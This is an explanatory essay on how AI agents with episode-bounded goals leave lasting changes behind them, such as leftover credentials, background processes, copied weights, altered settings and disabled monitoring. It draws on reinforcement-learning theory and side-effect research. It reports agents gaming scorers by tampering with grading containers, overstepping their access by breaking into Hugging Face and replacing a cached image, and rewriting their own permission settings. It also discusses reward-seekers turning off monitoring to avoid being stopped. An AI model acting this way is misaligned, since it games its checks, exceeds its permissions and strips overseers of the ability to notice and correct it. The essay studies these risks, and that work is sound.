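# Lasting real-world effects of AI agents pursuing episode-bounded goals

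## What an episode is, and what ends when it ends

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands and calling other services, and using the results to choose its next step. Most agents now have a large language model at their core. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that behaviour that earns a high numerical grade, the reward, becomes more frequent. The reward covers a limited stretch of activity, called an episode. An agent's horizon is how far ahead outcomes still count, and in training it extends only to the end of the episode.

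A model trained this way may end up with goals that don't extend past the end of the episode. Some safety researchers have seen promise in that. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents that never give up reward now for reward later, describes such agents as one possible route to safe general-purpose AI, since an agent with no interest in the future seems to have no reason to deceive anyone for later gain. But agents work on real computers, where a user account they create or a program they start can remain after the episode ends.

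### The return, and the cutoff at T

The standard formal account comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. It divides the world into an agent and an environment, and time into steps. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will. Sutton and Barto also place the calculation of the reward in the environment, reasoning that the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's control.

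The agent's objective is to make the expected return as large as possible. For a task with a natural end, such as a game or a trip through a maze, the return from step t is a plain sum:

G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)

Rewards up to the final step, T, have a weight of one, and any later rewards have a weight of zero. The textbook gets the same result by treating the end of an episode as an "absorbing state", which leads only to itself and yields a reward of zero forever. If an agent earns 1, 1 and 1 before the end, the full sequence is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and the sum stays at 3 no matter how many steps are counted.

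For agents built on language models, the sum is usually even simpler. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training might produce, describes a single reward at the end of the episode as standard practice. All the earlier rewards are then zero, so G(t) equals R(T) at every step, and the agent's first and last commands get the same grade.

Discounting is a different way of caring less about the future. The discounted return is

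G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 39% of its face value, and one fifty steps ahead for about 0.6%. The weight keeps shrinking, but unless γ is exactly zero it never gets there, so a big enough reward far away can still outweigh a small one nearby. A cutoff leaves no such tail. An outcome just before T counts in full, and an outcome just after T counts for nothing, whatever its size.

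The zero rewards after T are a notational convention. They do little harm in the textbook setting because the environment resets to a standard starting state after each episode, like a chessboard set up for a new game, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. The formula does not provide such a reset for an agent with a login to a company's servers.

### Two concepts of an episode

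T is also harder to locate than the textbook suggests. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode".

The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action within which training directly pressures the model to care about outcomes. An outcome falls inside it if it causally affects how training adjusts the model. Suppose a model acts at time 1, its action yields some gold coins at time 5, and at time 6 the training algorithm adjusts the model according to the number of coins. Outcomes up to time 5 are then inside the episode. The episode cannot be longer than training itself. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the episode lasts at most six months, because no adjustment could have depended on anything later, and it may be far shorter.

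The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-looking unit the developers have decided to call an episode, with reward given at its end. Examples include a game of chess and a chatbot's conversation with a user.

Developers often choose an intuitive episode that matches the incentivized one, but the two can differ. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that chooses once a day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent, where the developers call each day an episode. Training with policy gradients, the simplest algorithms, appears to push the agent to ignore the next day. Taking the point earns the agent one more point that day than giving does, whether or not the previous day's agent gave it 10, so each day's adjustment favours taking.

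Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran a test of this sort, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. A learner meant to be short-sighted fails if it cooperates. Of five agents trained by Q-learning whose results Carlsmith reprints, three learned to defect and two cooperated almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored reward from later rounds. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward each action has brought. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the benefit from that earlier choice is counted as reward for cooperating now.

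Selection among whole models can also lengthen an episode. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the last game. Although each game has its own reward, this procedure favours an agent that sacrifices early games to win the last one. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to exert much weaker pressure than direct adjustments to a model, though that depends on the details. In a milder version of the same problem, ordinary language-model training rewards a model for computing things that help it predict later word fragments, so a developer would be wrong to treat the prediction of one fragment as the whole episode.

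Redwood Research offers a more practical definition for agents, in which an episode is the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode can be shorter or longer than a transcript, so a transcript alone isn't enough to determine T. If developers train a model to do a job and then confess any cheating, and they reward the confession separately, one transcript contains two episodes. If they give several transcripts a single combined grade, the episode spans them all. Below, "episode" alone means the incentivized episode.

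### Four endings

When people say that an agent's episode is over, they may mean that the agent has stopped, that its reward is no longer being counted, that the sandbox is gone, or that the outside world has returned to its earlier state. In current practice, these happen at different times.

An agent's *run* is its activity from start to shutdown. On the coding benchmarks that *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted, a run ends when the agent declares the task done or uses up its budget. Hidden tests then check the state it left, so the reward does not yet exist when the agent stops. *Terminal-World* (2026), a project that generates practice environments for command-line agents, requires the same order in its instructions for writing scorers, the programs that grade an agent's work. Under these instructions, the scorer runs after the agent has finished, inside the same sandbox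 state, and must not assume a restart.

There is good reason to grade an agent after its run ends, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Veritas*, a system that writes scorers automatically. Its scorers therefore prioritise comparing the environment before and after the run wherever that comparison can settle the matter. On two of the paper's benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the scorer is given only the final state.

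This puts T some time after the agent's last action, and anything the agent left in place can affect its grade in between. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on both benchmarks, and on a third one, without solving any tasks. The official scorer ran its tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify and relied on the output, so the textbook's assumption that the reward lies beyond the agent's control was false in this case.

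A run can also continue after an episode ends. In Redwood Research's confession example, the model is still working after the reward for its main job is final.

A sandbox is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends one for tools that run arbitrary code. Its operator decides how long it lasts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, an add-on for the institute's testing software, creates a fresh sandbox for each test item and terminates it when the item is complete. In UK AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design*, a plan for testing whether agents can reproduce research papers, the agent exports its work, which is then graded in a second, clean sandbox. The designers wanted this because a reproduction might otherwise succeed only thanks to packages, files or settings that the agent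 had left in the first one.

Li and colleagues instead saved 198 end states in which an agent had submitted its work as complete although the hidden tests still failed. They then gave each state to a new agent with the original request, without mentioning the earlier attempt. Some of the saved machines were still running emulated computers. Five frontier agents had success rates 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start on one benchmark, and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on the other. The researchers picked only failed work, so these drops can't be used to estimate the effect of what an average agent leaves behind. But the results show that one agent's end state can affect the next agent's performance, even after the first agent's reward is settled.

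Even a perfect wipe erases only what is in the sandbox. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a payment module. The agent's sandbox is a container with network access and a login to the company's code-hosting service. The agent creates an access token on that service to download a private library, and rents a cloud server to speed up its tests. Wiping the sandbox would not revoke the token or shut down the server.

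| Time | Event | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 14:40 | The agent submits its repair and shuts down | Container, test database, token, cloud server |
| 14:45 | The scorer runs hidden tests and records a reward of 1, which nothing later can change | Container, test database, token, cloud server |
| 14:50 | The testing platform deletes the container | Token, cloud server |
| Next morning | Nobody has revoked the token or shut down the server | Token, cloud server |

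By 14:50 the agent has stopped, reward is no longer being counted and the sandbox is gone. The token and the server are still there, because resetting the container doesn't remove them, and they will remain until somebody acts on the hosting service and the cloud account. They are leftovers, meaning changes an agent made during an episode that are still there after it. The token also gives standing access, since anyone who holds it can get into the company's code.

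### A bounded episode is not a bounded goal

T describes training, which doesn't settle what the trained model cares about. An *episode-bounded goal* gives no weight to anything that happens after the episode ends, and *myopia* here means having only goals of that kind. Training on bounded episodes does not guarantee myopia. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Developers may even want the longer goal. A company that cannot wait a year to grade each decision might reward an agent today for decisions that look likely to raise next year's profit, and hope that the agent comes to care about next year's profit itself.

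*Open Problems with Myopia* draws the same distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition, and offers a thought experiment to tell them apart. An agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that seeks reward only within the current episode should press it every time. Over ten episodes, it gains 10 points and loses 90, for a total of −80, while an agent that never presses gets zero. The essay favors agents that press the button, because refusing means giving something up now for the sake of later, and it treats deception during training as the same kind of trade.

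The textbook uses "myopic" more narrowly, for an agent with γ at zero, which cares only about the next reward. Such an agent would never spend an hour reading documentation before writing any code, but an agent with an episode-bounded goal would if the reading raised its grade at T. If the episode lasts a month, the agent can plan for a month, and Carlsmith notes that one seeking reward would then have an incentive to join efforts to seize control of the reward process, provided those efforts brought it reward within the month. Bounding the goal limits how far ahead the agent's interests reach, but not how carefully it plans or how much it does within that span.

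Much of what an agent with an episode-bounded goal does will be instrumental. An *instrumental action* is one an agent takes to reach a goal, not for its own sake. In the payment example, the agent needed a library and did not want tokens for their own sake. Seeking reward can also be instrumental. OpenAI observes in a post on its alignment blog that a model that pursues its grader's approval may value that approval for its own sake, or may use it to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. An *on-episode reward-seeker* is a pure case of an agent with an episode-bounded goal, because its only final goal is high reward on the current episode.

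The token stopped mattering to an agent like that at 14:45, but it still matters to the company the next morning and for as long as it stays valid. What does the bound achieve if the effects continue after the goal ends at T?

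## Why an agent indifferent to the future still changes it

The payment agent had no plans for the token and the server it left behind. It had no interest in the next morning, so it had no reason to use them then, but it had no reason to remove them either. The argument that leads from a bounded goal to lasting changes has four steps:

1. The agent ranks its possible plans only by their results up to T.
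2. Some of the best plans use means that last beyond T.
3. Removing those means before T takes time or adds risk.
4. So the agent uses them and leaves them in place.

An agent that is indifferent to what happens after T has no reason to leave the future unchanged. If two plans score the same by T, and only one of them leaves a way into the company's systems, the agent ranks them equally. If the plan that leaves a way in scores slightly higher, the agent picks it. An agent that wanted the world after T to look as if it had never acted would have a preference about the future, and would give up some of its score to satisfy it.

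An episode-bounded goal can still cover the state of the world at T. An agent with the goal "no new accounts exist at 3 pm" would clean up without caring about 4 pm. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. It also isn't enough to show that the agent will leave a mess. This section's argument applies to goals that cover a task's result and little else, as many grading schemes do.

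Most tasks need no durable means. An agent can summarise a document or correct a formula without creating anything that lasts, apart from the work itself. The argument only requires that some tasks do need them, most likely jobs that require access to other systems and jobs whose results have to keep working until somebody checks them. A scorer often runs after the agent has stopped, so a web service the agent sets up, and everything it depends on, must still be working then. The agent can only remove things while it is running, before its grade is final, so a removal can lower the grade but will rarely raise it.

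A setting can be designed so that methods with lasting effects don't help an agent earn reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent in a closed room whose door opens only after the episode ends, so power in the outside world comes too late to affect its reward. An agent with a network connection can reach the outside world during the episode, so power there could still affect its reward.

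### An hour to finish a data job

Suppose an agent has an hour to merge customer records from two databases, and it needs administrator rights on one of them. It has three plans, with made-up but plausible chances of success:

| Plan | Chance of finishing by T | Access left after T |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for temporary access | 0.90 | None |
| Create a permanent administrator account | 0.97 | The account |
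| Create the account, then delete it | 0.965 | None |

Asking for access is the least reliable plan because the person who grants it may be away. Deleting the account lowers the chance of success by half a percentage point because the agent has to finish a little earlier and the deletion might interrupt a step still running under that account. The reward is 1 for a finished job and 0 otherwise, so each plan's expected reward equals its chance of success. The agent therefore creates the account and leaves it. Over 1,000 such jobs, it would finish about 970, compared with 965 if it always deleted the account, and would leave up to 1,000 administrator accounts behind.

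Now suppose the agent gives some weight to later harm. Let h be the harm that the company can expect from a leftover account after T, in units where a finished job is worth 1. Let w be the weight the agent puts on that harm, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for counting it in full. If deletion prevents all of the later harm, the two plans that use an account have these values:

leaving it: 0.97 − wh

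deleting it: 0.965

The agent deletes the account when wh is greater than 0.005, or in other words when w > 0.005/h.

If the job is worth $1,000 to the company, the company should prefer deletion once the expected harm exceeds $5. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in that costs $1 million is an expected harm of $100, so h is 0.1 and the agent deletes the account if w is above 0.05. If the expected harm equals the value of the job, the agent deletes the account if w is above 0.005.

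Even a steep discount can leave that much weight on later harm. With γ at 0.9, an agent would delete the account to prevent a harm as large as the job's value if the harm came up to 50 steps after the reward, because 0.9 to the power of 50 is about 0.0052. If the harm came at 51 steps, the agent would leave the account in place. An episode-bounded goal sets w to zero, so the agent always leaves the account in place.

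However, concern for the future would not make this agent ask permission. Creating and then deleting the account succeeds with probability 0.965, compared with 0.90 for asking, and neither plan leaves any access behind, so w does not affect the choice between them. An administrator account can also do damage within the hour. To get an indifferent agent to ask, the developers would have to penalize it by more than 0.07 for creating the account at all, or the company would have to answer requests for access more reliably.

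### By-products, ties and durable means

Some leftovers are by-products. While merging the records, the agent might fill a shared disk with logs or save copies of customer data in a temporary folder. Keeping the copies after it has used them doesn't raise its score, but they remain because deleting them takes time it could spend on the job.

Other lasting effects come from ties. If an agent scores the same whether it deletes the account or leaves it, the goal can't determine which one happens. The choice may then depend on a habit from training, the order in which the agent considers its options, or the computer's defaults. Those defaults often leave things in place, since an ordinary user account or file stays until somebody removes it. An agent that never thinks about deletion leaves all of its accounts in place, and even one that breaks the tie at random leaves half of them.

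A durable means can also be more reliable within the hour. A credential that expires after thirty minutes may run out in the middle of the job, while a program that restarts itself will recover from a crash at minute 40. If the agent doesn't know exactly when the scorer will run, it has another reason to choose something with no end date. The agent has no use for durability beyond T but gets it anyway, because few tools last exactly as long as an episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an extreme example, in which a myopic agent that maximises its overseer's approval has an incentive to modify the overseer's brain chemistry. That change could easily outlast the episode.

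The incentive needed to make an agent clean up depends on the source of the lasting effect. If the agent is otherwise indifferent, any reward for cleaning up is enough, however small, and a by-product usually takes little more. An agent that uses a durable means can sometimes get the benefit and still clean up, as the data agent could for 0.005. But if the means has to be in place when the scorer arrives, the agent may lose its whole reward by removing it earlier. In all these cases, the agent keeps nothing for use after T, since that would require a beyond-episode goal.

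### An easy goal, a shut door and free tidying

Carlsmith contrasts an agent that maximises paperclips across all time and space with one that only has to make three to five before 5 pm. The second agent can get more than 99% of the available value without a destructive grab for power. But Carlsmith also points out that a modest goal doesn't always limit what an agent does. An agent trying to solve one maths problem correctly might use huge amounts of computing power to keep checking its answer. A lot depends on whether the agent stops once the result is good enough.

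Suppose the data agent accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Asking for access doesn't meet that threshold, but the other two plans do, and the agent has no preference between them. If the threshold is 0.90, all three plans are equally acceptable. An agent with a lower threshold has less reason to create the account, but no more reason to delete it afterward.

An agent whose goal is to keep a door shut until noon could hold the handle, wedge the door, fit a timed lock, or weld the door to its frame. If somebody might push hard, the weld is the safest choice, and the timed lock is as good only if its clock can't run fast. Opening early fails the goal but staying shut past noon doesn't, so the agent does best with a means that lasts too long. It can't undo the weld before noon without risking its goal, and after noon it has no reason to, so the door stays shut until somebody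 cuts it open. An agent that must keep a server running until a test is over faces the same choice.

The agent with the door has no interest in defending its weld after noon, but a small change to its goal would remove that time limit. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants a number in a database, such as the record of its reward, never to be edited. That model would have an incentive to gain power and keep it for as long as the database existed, even if the work that earned the reward took only an hour.

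If tidying takes no effort, the third step of the argument fails. The threshold of 0.005 in the data example falls to zero, and the conclusion weakens from "the agent leaves the account" to "the agent may leave the account". Tidying usually takes some effort, because the agent has to keep track of what it created and avoid deleting anything the job still needs. But it often takes very little, and then even a small penalty for leaving things behind would change what the agent does, provided that someone notices them and imposes the penalty.

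### Side effects as unpriced costs

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. The harm from a leftover account is an externality because it falls on the company and doesn't count in the agent's reward. AI researchers came to the problem partly by asking what almost any agent would find useful, and partly by asking what an agent's objective leaves out.

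*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) traces the idea that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power to work by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and later by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. It quotes Bostrom's 2012 statement that certain instrumental values would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. In Atari games, for example, avoiding virtual death helps an agent whether its goal is to finish the game or only to satisfy its curiosity. Bostrom's statement doesn't require the final goal to last a long time. An agent merging two databases needs access to them whether it has an hour or a year.

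The same reasoning helps explain why some of the things an agent leaves behind are so dangerous. An agent has most reason to acquire things that are useful for many purposes, and those things are also useful to whoever finds them later. A thief could use an administrator account, but probably not a half-finished table of customer records with the columns in the wrong order.

An episode-bounded goal leaves out every variable dated after T. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result can be highly undesirable, as it was for King Midas.

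*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a forum post, disputes Russell's claim, arguing that extreme values are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly, which it never does. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim isn't obviously true if an agent only has to bring its variables to plausible values rather than extreme ones. Both objections are fair where extreme values are concerned, but one extra administrator account is not an extreme value of anything, and it can still do harm because the agent's goal didn't penalize creating it. Uncertainty can also lead an agent to choose durable means. The data agent creates an account partly because it can't be sure that anyone will answer its request.

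In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned the worry into a practical research problem. In their example, a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they couldn't list everything else the robot might break. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective that focuses on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". An agent with such an objective might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task, such as the half a percentage point the data agent gained.

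Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of things may reflect what people want. They also worried about the risk of future harm, and suggested, for example, that a cleaning robot should keep its water bucket out of rooms with delicate electronics even if it has no plans to mop there. A leftover account is a similar hazard, but the data agent has shut down and cannot remove it as the robot could remove its bucket. Their proposed remedies included an early form of what are now called impact penalties.

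*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for one form of the problem, irreversible side effects, in a small environment based on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there. Many lasting digital side effects are easy to reverse. The company could delete the account with one command, but the account lasts because nobody gives that command.

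*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of a world with limited resources, and an agent whose objective includes only some of those attributes. The paper proves that if the agent keeps optimising this objective until the process settles, it drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. This happens because the attributes compete for resources, so the agent takes resources from the omitted attributes and uses them for the included ones. For the data agent, the scarce resource is time, since deleting an account takes time away from the merge. Where cleaning up uses no scarce resource, the result gives no reason to expect a leftover, which fits the case of free tidying.

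### The power-seeking theorems and the length of the horizon

Turner and colleagues proved the best-known mathematical results on agents and power, which depend heavily on the length of the agent's horizon. They studied optimal policies. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. To make "most" precise, they took a reward function, rearranged its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counted the versions that favour each action.

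They defined the power of a state s as the average, over a range of reward functions R, of the best return the agent can get from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the best achievable return starting from s. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

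A small example from the paper shows how γ affects power. Rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent has only one possible future, and its power is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If it can visit the second state but has to come straight back, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). With γ close to 1, this is about 7/12, or 0.58, so an option the agent can only visit gives it less power than one it can keep. With γ close to 0, the agent is very short-sighted, and its power is close to 2/3, almost the same as if it could stay in the second state.

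Some of the theorems hold at every discount rate. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, and certain other conditions hold, then the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the second. But few environments have the necessary symmetries, according to the paper. Its more widely applicable theorem covers only γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. The well-known result about shutdown comes from that theorem. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions.

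Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also covers the case where γ is 0. Every action is then equally likely to be optimal, provided the environment is deterministic and rewards are drawn independently for each state. In one example with γ at 0.12, the optimal route has a probability of about 0.91 of going through the state with *less* power. γ also affects which actions gain the most power. When γ is 0, they are the ones that lead to the state with the most next moves. When γ is 1, no action gains more power than staying put, where that is possible.

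An agent with an hour-long episode and 500 commands to run before T has reason to look much further than one step ahead, but its time is limited. All rewards after T are zero, so every policy has a long-run average reward of zero, and the theorem about shutdown provides no way to rank them.

A narrower point carries over, that options are valuable to the agent as long as they can still affect its reward. Administrator rights at minute 10 let the data agent reach many more outcomes by minute 60. At minute 59 they are worth very little to it, and after T, nothing. So the theorems provide no reason for an agent with a bounded goal to keep its account after T or to delete it.

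In a footnote to an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith suggests that myopic agents are more likely to "give up" a type of power once they are "done with it". That is plausible, and it is a real advantage, because the data agent won't come back next week to use its account. But the last step of the argument still holds, because giving up an account can mean just forgetting about it, and then the account still works for anyone who has the password.

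A short horizon can also make an agent less careful. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents whose survival depends on a limited budget. They tend to seek risk when the horizon is short and become neutral or averse to it as the horizon grows. In one example, the agent stops choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. If an agent's users care about a longer period than the agent does, it may take more risk than they want. A developer who shortens episodes to discourage long-term plans may therefore also make the agent less cautious.

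### From optimal policies to trained models

All of this concerns agents that choose the best plan for their goal, which real models don't reliably do. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to generalise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), published three years before the incidents of 2026, judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak, with demonstrations only in toy environments.

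A trained model may not rank its plans by reward, and Carlsmith notes that it may well have a mixture of goals. Redwood Research likewise considers it far from certain that training will produce models that seek reward, and doesn't expect clear-cut reward-seekers. A real model might delete its account because it was instructed to, or because it learned from code by engineers who clean up after themselves.

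But the training process still counts results only up to T, so it can favour the same behaviour in a model that never thinks about reward. How strongly it does so depends on the size of the differences. Before a gap between two success rates, p and q, stands out from chance by two standard errors, each plan needs roughly this many tries:

n = 4 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

It takes about 100 tries to detect the difference between creating the account (0.97) and asking for access (0.90), but about 10,000 to detect the difference between leaving the account (0.97) and deleting it (0.965). The second difference has only a faint effect on training algorithms because, although they don't run significance tests, they learn from the same noisy results.

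A model trained on jobs like this one would soon learn to create an account instead of asking. It would learn very little about whether to delete the account afterwards. It might well keep a habit of tidying up that it had before training, but this reward would not teach it that habit.

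## The kinds of change that outlast an episode

The data agent left an administrator account behind, and the payment agent left a token and a rented server. Other agents might leave programs running, copies of a model's weights, altered settings or monitoring that no longer works. Since the agent has stopped, how long each of these lasts depends on the underlying computer systems.

### Acquired credentials

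A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof that its holder may use the system, such as a password or a cryptographic key. One kind is a token, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. An agent with its own credential, like the data agent with its account, doesn't have to wait for somebody to grant it access.

A credential can outlast the agent that obtained it because the server that accepts it usually doesn't check whether that agent is still running. After the agent stops, an employee, a thief or a later agent that found the credential in a file may still be able to use it.

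Some servers look up each token in a database, so deleting the entry ends the token at once. Other tokens contain their own expiry date and a digital signature that reveals any tampering, and the server only has to check those. According to *Access Token Lifetime*, a guide to OAuth 2.0 (a common standard for giving programs access to accounts), a service has no direct way to cancel this second kind of token. Services therefore give these tokens short lives, from several hours to a couple of weeks.

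A short-lived access token often comes with a refresh token, which a program can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The guide describes a typical arrangement in which the refresh token never expires. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a working draft of an addition to the standard, notes that OAuth 2.0 has no rule about when refresh tokens should expire. A service can set an end date for the user's permission, or it can cancel a refresh token that has gone unused for some time. In the draft's example, the permission lasts 10 days and a program must exchange the token at least every 7 days. If an agent obtained that token and never exchanged it, the token would stop working after 7 days. If the agent left a program running that kept exchanging it, access would last until day 10, or could last indefinitely if the permission had no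 end date.

A credential with no expiry date works until someone revokes it, and often nobody does. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 64% of the working credentials it found in public code in 2022 still worked four years later, as did 66% of those found in 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025 when checked at the same time. If those groups are comparable, owners revoke about a quarter of leaked credentials early on and few of the rest later. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and its figures include credentials leaked by people as well as by agents, but agents' tokens may well last as long. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found almost no work on retiring a token once the agent's authority has lapsed.

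### Spawned processes

A process is a running program. One process can start another, and programmers call them parent and child. On Linux and similar systems, a child can keep running after its parent ends. According to the manual page *_Exit(3p)*, ending a process "does not directly terminate its children". The operating system assigns the child a new parent and lets it run. When a person logs out, the system may send a signal that stops the programs started in that session. Web servers and similar services have to keep working when nobody is logged in, so they run in a way that the signal doesn't affect.

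An agent might start a long download in the background while it works on something else, or set up a web service that has to be running when the scorer arrives. The wording of a request can also lead it to start something permanent. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of harmless-looking requests that cause agents to do damage, attributed 10.3% of the cases it classified to phrases such as "continues after closing" and "resumes after reboot". The agents responded by setting up background services or creating files that never stopped growing.

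In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and chat access, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch for the file to go out of date. The agent started two scripts that ran in endless loops, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly predicted that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running. In another test, an agent that was supposed to keep a conversation going scheduled a job that would check for new messages indefinitely.

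A forgotten process is often useless, but if it accepts connections from the network, outsiders may be able to use it. The process ends when it finishes or crashes, when somebody stops it, or when the machine shuts down. Deleting a container ends every process inside it. A forgotten rented server, like the payment agent's, keeps running and would cost $1,440 over a 30-day month at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour.

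### Copied weights

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with those files, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model. Few tasks give an agent a reason to copy the weights, but an agent doing AI research might, for example, copy a saved version of a model to a faster machine to test it, or keep a backup in case an experiment ruins the original. An agent might also want extra copies of itself working on its task, if it could get the computers to run them.

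Large models take a long time to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, so an agent couldn't finish within an hour-long episode. On a connection ten times as fast, copying would take less than half an hour.

Once the copy exists, it needs no further work from the agent. A later agent, an employee, or an outsider with access to it could run it. It lasts until somebody deletes it, which is simple if the company controls every place it might be. After agents in an internal test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the research model mainly responsible into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. A company can't do that with a copy on an outsider's disk, and may never know how many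 more the outsider has made.

### Altered infrastructure

Infrastructure is the shared equipment, software and settings that other programs depend on. An agent may alter it to get past an obstacle. If a firewall blocks a download, allowing all traffic can be quicker than finding the one address the download needs. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* attributed 12.6% of its cases to instructions with unclear scope about system settings, such as a request to enable password login. The agents then made system-wide changes that weakened security.

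Computers usually save their settings to disk and reload them at every start, so a changed setting survives a restart. The change affects everyone who uses the system, most of whom won't know about it, and lasts until somebody reverses it or a fresh installation overwrites it. Agents also have settings files, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that all three coding agents it examined could rewrite their own when running in a mode that bypasses permission checks. One agent's change can then affect how the next one behaves, even if the next one starts with no memory of the first.

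A cache keeps copies of files so that repeated requests don't each have to go back to the source. *HTTP Caching*, the RFC Editor's standard for web caches, defines a stored copy as fresh while the cache can reuse it without checking with the source. Many people may share a cache, so one wrong copy can reach all of them until it expires or somebody clears it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software image in a shared cache, though the company found no evidence that any other job ran the substitute.

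*InfraBench* (2026) had agents fix faulty computer systems, then checked whether the service worked and whether anything was left behind. On one task, agents passed only 1 of 54 cleanup checks because a marker of the incident remained in almost every trial. On another, they passed 188 of 432, and the failures included leftover packages and incorrect scheduler limits. A test of whether the service worked would have missed all of these failures. Only these two tasks included cleanup checks, and some of what remained may have come from the original fault, so the results don't show how often agents leave things behind in general.

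### Disabled monitoring

Monitoring software records what happens on a computer and alerts people to anything suspicious. An agent might turn it off because it blocks an installation or slows down a test. An agent that seeks reward has another reason to disable it, since monitoring can lead somebody to stop the agent before it finishes. In both cases, the agent benefits before the episode ends.

Monitoring that an agent has turned off stays off without further effort. Anyone whose actions it would have recorded can take advantage, including an intruder who arrives months later and knows nothing about the agent. Most lasting changes without an expiry date end because somebody notices them, but turning off monitoring removes one of the main ways to notice. A separate system has to detect that the monitoring has stopped. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review of break-ins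 by Google's security investigators, recommends alerts for logs that stop unexpectedly.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also gives some idea of how long an intrusion can go undiscovered where monitoring is missing. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that human attackers install on network devices that often lack monitoring, the average was 393 days. Missing monitoring can't explain the whole difference, because a few very long cases raise an average more than a median, and the groups that use BRICKSTORM work hard to stay hidden. The backdoor also routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up.

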